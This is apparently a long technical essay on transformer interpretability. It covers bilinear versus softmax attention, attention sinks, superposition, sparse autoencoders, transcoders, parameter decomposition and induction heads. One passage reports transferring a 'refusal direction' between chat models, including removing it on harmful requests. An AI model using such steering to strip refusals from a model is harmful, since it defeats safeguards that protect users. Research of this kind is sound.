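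Softmax attention has no exact shortcut of this kind. *Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) notes that exact softmax attention takes about n² time under standard complexity assumptions, and that near-linear approximations work only if the entries of the queries and keys are small.

### Training with and without softmax

Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb to find out whether tensor transformers perform well enough to be worth studying. He combined each type of MLP (bilinear or SwiGLU) with each type of attention (bilinear or softmax) and measured how much data each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

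The type of MLP made almost no difference, as in the earlier comparisons of loss. Switching to bilinear attention made results slightly worse, and the full tensor transformer needed about 4% more batches of data. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor variants did much worse.

Riggs doesn't conclude that tensor transformers improve with scale. His code came from modded-nanoGPT, a public project whose architecture and training settings are closely tuned to softmax models the size of GPT-2 Small. Those settings may have favoured softmax most at that size. Determining whether scale or tuning explains the results would require searching for good settings again at each size.

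The 4% figure itself also has caveats. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters because of the extra query and key matrices. As a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, a published variant of softmax attention that is supposed to need about a third less data or a third fewer parameters. It did about 100% worse in his setup, and he couldn't say whether the cause was scale, settings or a bug. Results from this setup may therefore be unreliable for any unfamiliar attention layer, including the bilinear one.

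Speed is also uncertain. Softmax attention ran much faster because it used optimised GPU code that bilinear attention lacked, and Riggs assumed equal time per step. He also normalised the queries and keys, which a pure tensor network can't do, so his models were not quite polynomials. Overall, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. He later called tensor transformers "conservatively 90% as efficient" as normal ones.

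With only one model per combination, the experiment can't show how much of the 4% is due to chance. Still, the result makes it unlikely that removing softmax ruins a model of this size. The experiment provides little evidence about long texts, where a bilinear head's fixed memory should matter most, or about whether the heads in the four models do similar things.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

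In softmax models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Bilinear models may lack this pattern, which is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. If the first token's value vector is small, attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

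Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having an attention sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B had sinks. Sinks also appeared in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters, so they transfer between small and large softmax models. Replacing the text with random tokens lowered Llama 3's share only to 91%.

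The first token usually has massive activations too. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. They appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how one leads to the other. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This moves it towards a direction that an early MLP layer greatly amplifies. In all seven Llama and Qwen models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary triggers this effect when placed first. The amplification produces very large values in a few coordinates, which stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them. In between, RMSNorm divides the vector by its size, which comes almost entirely from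 those coordinates, so different first tokens become nearly the same vector. Their keys are therefore nearly the same too, and a head can learn queries that always match them.

The same paper's quadratic analysis of the amplifying layer in Llama 2 7B, described earlier, assumed that Swish barely changes the gate values for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found this approximately true in only one. They propose that a single coordinate of the layer's input triggers massive activations. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, this coordinate was about 8.8 for the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the layer random vectors, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest value into that coordinate, but not if they moved it into either of two others.

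Mao and colleagues also show that the output becomes quadratic in this coordinate as it grows. If its value is z, the output approaches

z² Σ_a L_a R_a D_a

where L_a and R_a are the weights from that coordinate to hidden unit a, D_a is the unit's output column, and the sum includes only units whose gate is positive. In Llama 3.2 1B, one unit out of 8,192 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients (each coefficient being L_a R_a times the length of D_a). A bilinear layer would have the same formula with every unit included, and it would respond equally to z and −z. A SwiGLU layer switches on different units for each sign, which explains why the trigger works in only one direction in a given model. The layer is still close to quadratic here, but the interaction matrix computed by ignoring Swish can include units that are actually off.

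### Is normalisation the cause?

The best evidence about softmax comes from models that Gu and colleagues trained with different attention functions. Each had about 60 million non-embedding parameters and was trained on 5 billion tokens.

| Attention weight | Made to sum to one? | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the score (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of the score | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
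| Sigmoid of the score | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| The score itself, which can be negative | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in normalisation, and only the normalised one has many sinks. For the models without normalisation, Gu and colleagues had to estimate each token's share of attention from its unnormalised weight. They also found no massive activations in these models. Sinks were also rare without normalisation at 1 billion parameters, where switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

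In another experiment, they gave every softmax head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, and the massive activations disappeared. When they replaced the zero vector with a large fixed one, the sinks moved back. Heads apparently need a place to put attention where it adds nothing to the output. The learned term in DeepSeek-V4's softmax denominator acts like an extra key with a constant score and a value of zero, so the model has less need to use the first token as a sink.

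*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention can't do some tasks without a sink. In the paper's task, an attention layer must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a softmax layer put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output correct, and the layer then couldn't output their average at the trigger. At non-trigger positions, it must therefore put nearly all its weight on a start-of-text marker with no content. A layer that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task with no weight on the marker.

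The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo points to similar heads in large models. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. One in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer, so it doesn't explain why almost every head in Llama 3 has one.

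Models can keep softmax and still lose their sinks, so normalisation isn't the whole cause. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the output of attention by a gate computed from the current token, which removed significant sinks from every layer. Sharing the gate between heads, or making it less sparse, brought them back. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* repeated this test, and tested many other changes, in 7-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

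| Change to the 7B model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU MLPs instead of SwiGLU | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| More attention layers instead of MLPs | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation after each layer | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
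| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

A softmax head needs some way to output almost nothing, and it uses a sink when the architecture offers no better one. Massive activations can create sinks but aren't necessary for them, since extra normalisation removed most of the activations' size and left the sinks in place. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes getting the same result by weakening the training signal through the value vectors.

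Given the results for head dimension, a small softmax transformer with very narrow heads may have hardly any sinks, even though it uses the same attention function as a full-scale model.

### Could a tensor transformer have sinks?

A bilinear head doesn't need an attention sink to output zero. Its weights don't have to sum to one, and if one query is orthogonal to all the keys, every weight at that position is zero. One score can also gate the other. If W_K gives every token nearly the same key, s_ij depends almost entirely on the current token and scales all the t_ij together. This is close to the per-head gate that removes sinks from softmax models.

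Bilinear attention can also solve Ran-Milo's task. Let both scores be 1 when the current token is the trigger and the earlier token is not the start-of-text marker, and 0 otherwise. The head then outputs the sum of those earlier tokens at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the average, and Ran-Milo's ReLU layer needs the same division.

Massive activations are still possible in principle, because a bilinear MLP amplifies large inputs quadratically, as the SwiGLU layer does in Mao and colleagues' analysis. But the models in which Gu and colleagues found no massive activations also had SwiGLU layers, so a layer that can produce them evidently doesn't always do so. A bilinear head might also put a large weight on the first token for another purpose, such as adding a constant vector to the residual stream.

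Sinks probably depend on the attention and hardly at all on the MLP. If so, the TinyStories models of Pearce and colleagues, which combine bilinear MLPs with softmax attention, should have sinks if their heads are wide enough, and tensor transformers should have few or none. Riggs has published his trained models, so anyone could test this by computing the first token's share of the absolute attention weights in each. But he normalised the queries and keys, and a similar step nearly eliminated massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter softmax experiments. A fair test would therefore need softmax models with the same normalisation.

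If the prediction is right, comparing attention patterns will make the two kinds of model look more different than they are. A softmax head that attends almost entirely to the first token and a tensor transformer head whose attention weights are all near zero may both be doing nothing until the right trigger appears. Comparing what the heads add to the residual stream would reveal this similarity.

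### What remains unexplained in softmax attention

A finding about bilinear attention is also hard to check against full-scale models because researchers understand softmax attention poorly. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published a preliminary update on this problem, *Progress on Attention*. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer transformer using a new kind of transcoder that moves features between token positions. Each of the transcoder's 100,000 features could use any weighted combination of the attention patterns in one layer.

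With every feature restricted to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret, with more attention between apparently unrelated tokens. This is evidence of superposition across attention heads, in which a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads and uses each head for several behaviours. Superposition also seems to occur across layers, since a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones.

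Superposition also makes negative weights less of a difference between bilinear and softmax attention. A single softmax head can't attend negatively, but two heads with opposite outputs can do so together, because the difference between their positive patterns can have either sign. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, though they don't know what these features are for. A rule that a bilinear model implements with one negative weight may therefore have a counterpart spread over several heads in a softmax model, which a head-by-head comparison would miss.

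The largest gap is that nobody can yet explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model must attend to one of the answers and all the interesting reasoning lies in that choice. They tried to rebuild each head's scores from pairs of features, one active on the query side and one on the key side. With each feature limited to a single direction, they struggled to match the original patterns using a reasonably small number of active features. About 1,000 features related to induction heads accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding others barely improved it. The researchers suspect that single directions are too simple and have moved on to features with several dimensions.

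Bilinear attention would not solve this problem. In any model, the pre-softmax score s_ij is an exact sum of interactions between query features and key features. With 50 active features at each position, this sum has 2,500 terms. A bilinear weight is the product of two such sums, so it has 6.25 million terms. Removing softmax eliminates the competition between tokens, but a researcher still has to find the few terms that matter, among many more candidates. Running Jermyn and colleagues' method on both the softmax and the bilinear models that Riggs trained would show how much of the difficulty comes from softmax. If the method does equally badly on both, the main obstacle is the choice of features.

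## Do feature decompositions hold in full-scale models?

Jermyn and colleagues, like Pearce and colleagues, assumed that features are directions in superposition and that a sparse dictionary can recover them. This picture draws heavily on *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper about networks with no attention and sometimes only one hidden dimension. Researchers have since tested it on some of the largest language models, so it is a good case for studying how far findings from tiny networks transfer.

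### The toy model and its predictions

The toy network has to pass n features through m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

and training minimises the average of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

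A simple example has two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S, and one hidden dimension. With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature perfectly but can only output a constant for the second, so its average loss is p/3 − p²/4. With W = (1, −1), it stores the two features in opposite directions and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These outputs are exact unless both features are active, when each is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the average loss is p²/3.

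If both features are always active, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.33, while dropping one feature gives 0.08. If each is active 5% of the time, sharing gives 0.0008 and dropping one gives 0.016. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. As p falls below that value, the better of these two solutions switches abruptly from dropping a feature to superposing both, which the paper calls a phase change. In larger toy networks, equally important features form regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. When importance varies, the most important features tend to get a dimension each, others share, and the least important are dropped.

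If language models work this way, they should represent far more features than they have dimensions, and single hidden units should often respond to several unrelated things. Wider models should also be able to represent rarer features. The regular shapes are a weaker prediction because they require features to be equally important and independent, whereas the features of text differ in importance and depend on one another. The phase change is hard to test in a large model because nobody can vary how often a concept occurs in language while holding everything else fixed.

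### SoLU and the cost of removing superposition

The earliest evidence from large models came from an attempt to get rid of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of the MLP so that features would line up with individual hidden units (neurons). Their function, SoLU, multiplies the hidden vector by its own softmax:

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

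This softmax runs over the neurons of one layer and is separate from the one in attention. A feature stored on one neuron stays almost unchanged, with (4, 0, 0, 0) remaining roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks, with (1, 1, 1, 1) becoming (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it recovered all the lost performance in models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers read the text that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron judging whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons met this threshold, compared with 35% of ordinary ones.

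The result held across a large range of smaller models but mostly disappeared in the largest, a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, where the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers judged only 60 neurons per model, so this gap amounts to about five neurons and could easily be chance. To explain the decline, they suggest that neurons in a larger model may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or that SoLU may work less well in deep networks.

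The normalisation step also partly reversed SoLU's suppression of features spread over many neurons. SoLU gives these features small activations, but normalisation scales the whole vector back up whenever no neuron-aligned feature is present. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron for the words "left" and "right", where many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after normalisation. SoLU had made some features easier to see but probably pushed others into activations so small that a researcher would overlook them. Elhage and colleagues also grew more pessimistic about their test later, because a neuron can be easy to interpret when strongly active and still mix features when weakly active.

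SoLU is the closest precedent for using bilinear layers to make models interpretable. It supports the general idea, since two models with the same loss differed a good deal in how readable their neurons were. It also gives a reason to doubt that interpretability can improve without hurting performance. The model lost performance when SoLU suppressed superposition and regained it when normalisation let superposition back in, which Elhage and colleagues took as circumstantial evidence that language models need superposition. Bilinear layers are not designed to remove superposition, so they may avoid this drop in performance, but their eigenvectors then run into the problem of non-orthogonal features described earlier.

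SoLU models also gave some support to the prediction about size. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model had several, each for a particular hexadecimal character. A feature in a small model may therefore have several counterparts in a large one, none of them an exact match.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, 2025) gives more direct evidence of superposition. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width of a model that packs in many features should halve the interference between them. In a version of the toy model with strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for many distributions of feature frequency. Several families of open language models followed roughly the same law. However, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, and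 a model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions has to superpose its token vectors. The result is weaker evidence about the abstract features in the middle layers, because nobody knows how many of those there are. Other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size.

### Sparse dictionaries at full scale

Many of the features that SAEs find in very large models are interpretable. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers held it at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. The evidence for this feature includes a causal intervention,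 the strongest of the three grades of transfer.

Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's layer types, so these results don't show whether feature decompositions hold in models with gated MLPs. For open models, Google DeepMind has released SAEs for every layer of several Gemma 2 models and, in December 2025, for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Gemma's MLPs are gated with GELU, a function with nearly the same shape as Swish. Researchers have also found interpretable SAE features in Llama and Qwen models, which use SwiGLU. A gated MLP evidently doesn't prevent SAEs from finding interpretable directions in a model's activations. This is unsurprising, because SAEs don't use information about how the MLP computed those activations.

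How much an SAE misses depends on the measure. OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature SAE on one layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed no better than it had after 10% of its pretraining compute, a figure cited in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026). This measure is harsh because the last improvements in loss take most of the compute. In that paper's 67-million-parameter model, a loss of 2.95 instead of 2.71 corresponds to 11% of the compute. GPT-4's performance still dropped a lot when only one layer was replaced, and explaining the whole model would require replacing every layer.

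Some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct probably consists of rare features that a larger dictionary would pick up. The toy picture predicts that all of it does, but Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that about half of the SAE error vector could be predicted linearly from the activations, and that larger SAEs mostly reconstructed poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. This suggests that the dictionaries have systematic errors that adding entries won't fix.

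### Features that are not separate directions

One systematic failure is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. An SAE may have a feature for "starts with S" that is active on most such words but not on "short". The feature for "short" represents the first letter instead, because its direction already contains the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty favors this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. Absorption can't happen in the basic toy model, where features are independent and none implies another. As a result of absorption, someone who switches off the "starts with S" feature may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of "short".

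Some features also need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and that changing the position on this circle changes the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. An SAE can cover a circle with several separate directions, but its list of features doesn't show that these directions belong together or what order they go in.

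Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the directions with quadratic forms. A feature's activation is

z_i = xᵀW_i x

which is the formula for one output of a bilinear layer. The form x₁² + x₂² has the same value all the way round a circle, so a single feature can represent the circle, and its eigenvectors give the plane in which the circle lies. The autoencoder reconstructs every product x_j x_k instead of x itself. A 1,024-dimensional activation has about a million such products, but the reconstruction error depends only on the feature activations and the overlaps between features, so the products never have to be written out. Training one of these autoencoders took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. Like a bilinear layer without biases, the method can't tell an activation from its opposite.

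Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 combined features in Qwen3-0.6B, a SwiGLU model. Most were largely linear, but roughly half also had some curved or clustered structure. In one, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. They hand-picked the published pictures, and some randomly chosen features are less tidy. For example, one mixes words like "global" with words like "believe", apparently because the two groups share a subspace.

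Dooms and Gauderis suggest that SwiGLU models suit this method well. Reconstruction error was about 20% higher on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, whose MLPs have no gate. But they found that better models of similar size generally gave lower errors, and these two older models are worse at predicting text, so the gate may not explain the difference. A comparison of bilinear, SwiGLU and ungated models trained on the same text would separate the two explanations.

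*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three types of autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters). Features made from a single squared direction gave the highest error, sparse sums of squared directions did better, and unrestricted quadratic forms did best. Five dimensions captured most of the typical sparse sum, but the unrestricted forms used nearly all the available dimensions. The low-dimensional shapes therefore partly reflect the constraints the researchers imposed, and may not match the structure of the model's representations.

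The same paper reports that when two of these autoencoders differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, their individual features agreed by just 15 to 50%. Their overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. If the features of two autoencoders for one model can disagree this much, finding different features in a bilinear model and a SwiGLU model is weak evidence that the models differ. A fair comparison would first measure how much the features vary between autoencoders for the same model.

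### Transcoders and their failures

A bilinear layer's interaction matrix shows exactly how the layer computes its output. For a SwiGLU layer, researchers usually replace the MLP with a transcoder and read the transcoder's weights, so they don't have to account for the gate. Each transcoder feature has one vector that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it. The dot product of one feature's writing vector and a later feature's reading vector gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which is valid for any input on which both features are active.

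The obvious risk is that the transcoder gets the right output by the wrong route. Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2025 with a toy layer that takes absolute values, whose transcoder memorised an input that recurred in the training data. A simpler case shows how it works. Suppose a layer copies three non-negative inputs to three outputs, and in the training data either one input is active or all three are exactly 1. An honest transcoder has a feature for each input, so it uses three features on (1, 1, 1). A sparser one suppresses each of those features when another input is active, and adds a fourth:

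ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes (1, 1, 1)

The transcoder reproduces all the training data with only one feature active at a time. But on the unseen input (1, 1, 0) it outputs nothing, while the real layer outputs (1, 1, 0). On the memorised example, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises all three of the transcoder's outputs, when only the first should change. Someone reading the transcoder would report a special mechanism for the memorised example that the layer doesn't have.

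Training also rewards cross-layer transcoders for misrepresenting how a model computes its outputs. Their features read from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, which makes circuits shorter. Suppose the first MLP detects that the text is in French and the second uses this to make French words more likely. A faithful description needs two features, but a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that reads the input to the first MLP and writes to the outputs of both. Critics argued in February 2026 that the sparsity penalty therefore pushes these transcoders towards unfaithful circuits. The error is invisible as long as the two steps always occur together. Erasing the French direction between the two layers would reveal it, because the real second MLP would stop promoting French words while the transcoder's feature would keep promoting them.

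Bilinear models could help here even if their own features never transfer. The weights of a bilinear layer show the true interaction between any two inputs, so a researcher could train transcoders on the layer and measure how often they imply a mechanism that it doesn't have. The researcher could then judge the training recipe before anyone relies on it for a SwiGLU model.

### Splitting the weights instead

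Parameter decomposition avoids the imitation by dividing up the model's own weights. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learned a set of components that were each as large as the whole network and together summed to the original weights. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), APD kept only the components with the highest attributions on each example and trained them to reproduce the original model's output. It took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on anything but toy models.

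Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so they can describe computations in superposition. For each token, a separate network predicts how necessary each piece is. Training then switches the unnecessary pieces partly or fully off in random combinations and checks that the model's output stays the same.

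Removing random combinations of pieces guards against invented mechanisms. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, so they would appear unnecessary in a test that always removed both. Removing only one would show that the model depends on it. The same check discourages splitting one mechanism into many specialised copies, because any copies left on would add up to too large an output.

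VPD, the 2026 successor by Bushnaq and colleagues, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, softmax attention and ungated GELU MLPs. Of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use, about 205 mattered for a typical token.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining compute |
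|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted necessity | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is similar to the 10% for GPT-4, though the VPD figure covers nearly the whole model and the GPT-4 figure covers a single layer. The models differ so much in size that the comparison doesn't mean much. At the same number of active parts, VPD had lower loss than transcoders trained on the same small model. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the methods with matching objectives, but the transcoders did worse than VPD when tested on an objective they weren't trained on.

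VPD did much better on splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. VPD's stable count is good evidence that the number of pieces reflects something about the model, at least for a model this small. VPD is weaker on robustness. After a 20-step search for harmful removals, the output distribution already differed noticeably from the original (a KL divergence of 0.83). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so switching off supposedly unnecessary pieces had wrecked the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some fragility is acceptable because extremely rare combinations may not matter to an explanation, but they also think their method should do better.

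Splitting W_Q and W_K into pieces has already made some progress on the attention problem that Jermyn and colleagues ran into, because it turns each pre-softmax score into an exact sum over pairs of pieces. In one layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, so there were only 720 pairs to examine. One pair was strongest for recent tokens and spread over several heads. Removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. A head-by-head analysis would have attributed most of this behaviour to the one head where it was most visible.

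Nothing in the procedure requires a particular activation function, so it should run on SwiGLU layers, but the evidence so far comes from a small ungated model. Bilinear layers would offer an extra advantage. If L splits into pieces u_c v_cᵀ and R into pieces r_e s_eᵀ, then

Lx ⊙ Rx = Σ_ce (v_c · x)(s_e · x)(u_c ⊙ r_e)

so the hidden vector is an exact sum over pairs of pieces, as the attention score is. In a SwiGLU layer, Swish acts on the sum of all the gate's pieces, and their contributions can't be separated this way. Decomposing a bilinear and a SwiGLU model trained on the same text would show whether training produces similar pieces in both, using a method that treats the two alike.

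### Carrying directions between models

A more direct test of whether two models share features is to take a direction from one and use it in the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on similar text with the same tokenizer draw on a common set of features, and that each model stores a different projection of them. If so, a single affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) should turn the small model's activations into approximately those of the large one. They fitted such maps and used them to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. A vector for dogs from Gemma 2B, once mapped, made the 9-billion-parameter Gemma write about dogs.

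Bello and colleagues also found that the SAE dictionaries of the two Gemma models were closer to being linear transformations of each other than random matrices were. This is consistent with the models sharing features, but doing better than random matrices is weak evidence for it. A linear map from a narrower model also reaches only as many dimensions of the wider model as the narrower one has, so it can't supply distinctions that the narrower model never learned.

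Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using 11 chat models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of models, they fitted a linear map and used it to transfer three kinds of direction from one model to the other: one that makes a model refuse requests, one that scores answers by correctness, and one that separates positive from negative reviews. They then compared each transferred direction with one built in the target model.

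| Direction and test | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With unlabelled prompts from the task added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, added to harmless requests | 54% of the target's own effect | 102% |
| Refusal, removed on harmful requests | 71% | 82% |
| Correctness, ARC science questions | 16% of the target's own gain | 88% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |
| Review sentiment (accuracy; the target's own was 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

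Random directions had almost no effect on refusal. Model size made little difference, since a refusal direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 worked at 101% of full strength in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Directions also transferred between model families without loss once the map was fitted on the right prompts. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough.

The kind of text used to fit the map matters because the fitting method, ridge regression, shrinks directions that its data rarely cover. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems carried 2% of the refusal effect. If the data have total squared variation s along a direction, the map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of that direction, where λ is the penalty strength, so it keeps only 10% when s = λ/9. Armstrong and colleagues used this relationship to score how well a map's data cover a given direction,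 and the score tracked the results across more than 16,000 runs.

The 102% is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks, because that map was fitted on the target's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which nearly reveal where the target separates them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal direction could be rebuilt in the target from the same prompts. The 54% is better evidence because it comes from a map fitted on ordinary questions. However, Armstrong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Syed in which a misalignment direction, when transferred across four model families, changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. Poor coverage could explain that failure, but nobody seems to have tested this.

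All 11 models have softmax attention and gated MLPs, though the results hold across a small difference in the gates, which use GELU in Gemma and Swish in the others. None of the models is bilinear, nor were any in the study by Bello and colleagues. Even a perfect match would be evidence only about what the residual stream represents, since two models can produce the same refusal direction through quite different MLP computations.

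Riggs's four 500-million-parameter models would suit the missing experiment because they were trained on the same text. A researcher could fit maps between their residual streams, use the maps to transfer SAE directions from a bilinear model to a SwiGLU one, and measure the effect of adding and removing those directions. Repeating the test on two SwiGLU models trained from different random starting weights would show how much mismatch to expect when the architecture stays the same.

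## Do circuits found in small transformers persist in large ones?

Two models can share a direction but compute it differently, so circuits must be tested separately. Researchers have compared small and large models most closely on two behaviours, repeating a sequence from earlier in the text and adding numbers. As far as is publicly known, all the models in these comparisons use softmax attention and none has bilinear layers. The results therefore tell us more about the effects of size and training than about whether findings from bilinear models transfer.

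### The induction head in a two-layer model

A one-layer attention-only model can make a token more likely because it appeared earlier, but it can't look up what followed the current token last time. Elhage and colleagues found that a two-layer model can, by using two heads in sequence. If the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the two-layer model can look up that "Lovelace" followed "Ada" the first time.

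1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the stream. The stream at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came before.
2. In the second layer, an induction head compares the second "Ada" with these copied identities. It finds a match at "Lovelace", attends there and raises the logit of "Lovelace".

Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, and let P be the product W_O W_V of the previous-token head. The induction head's attention score for positions i and j then includes the term

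e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e_(j−1)

which is large when the current token is the same as the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head changes what the second head's keys contain. A single ordinary layer can't do it, since its key at position j depends only on the token at j.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested its account of induction heads in two ways. It first computed, for all pairs of tokens, the attention term that compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. For the induction heads, this term had almost entirely positive eigenvalues, as did the part of each head that copies. The paper also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, which lack the usual statistics of text, and the heads still attended to the right places. When a head found no match, it attended to the first token and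 did almost nothing, an early example of the behavior now called an attention sink.

Even in two-layer models, the two-step description is incomplete. In a comment published with Anthropic's follow-up paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones in similar models. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting it also match on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%. The extended rule therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

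### From 13 million to 13 billion parameters

In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. They couldn't multiply out the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition works for a softmax model of any size, but it doesn't require the head to use K-composition.

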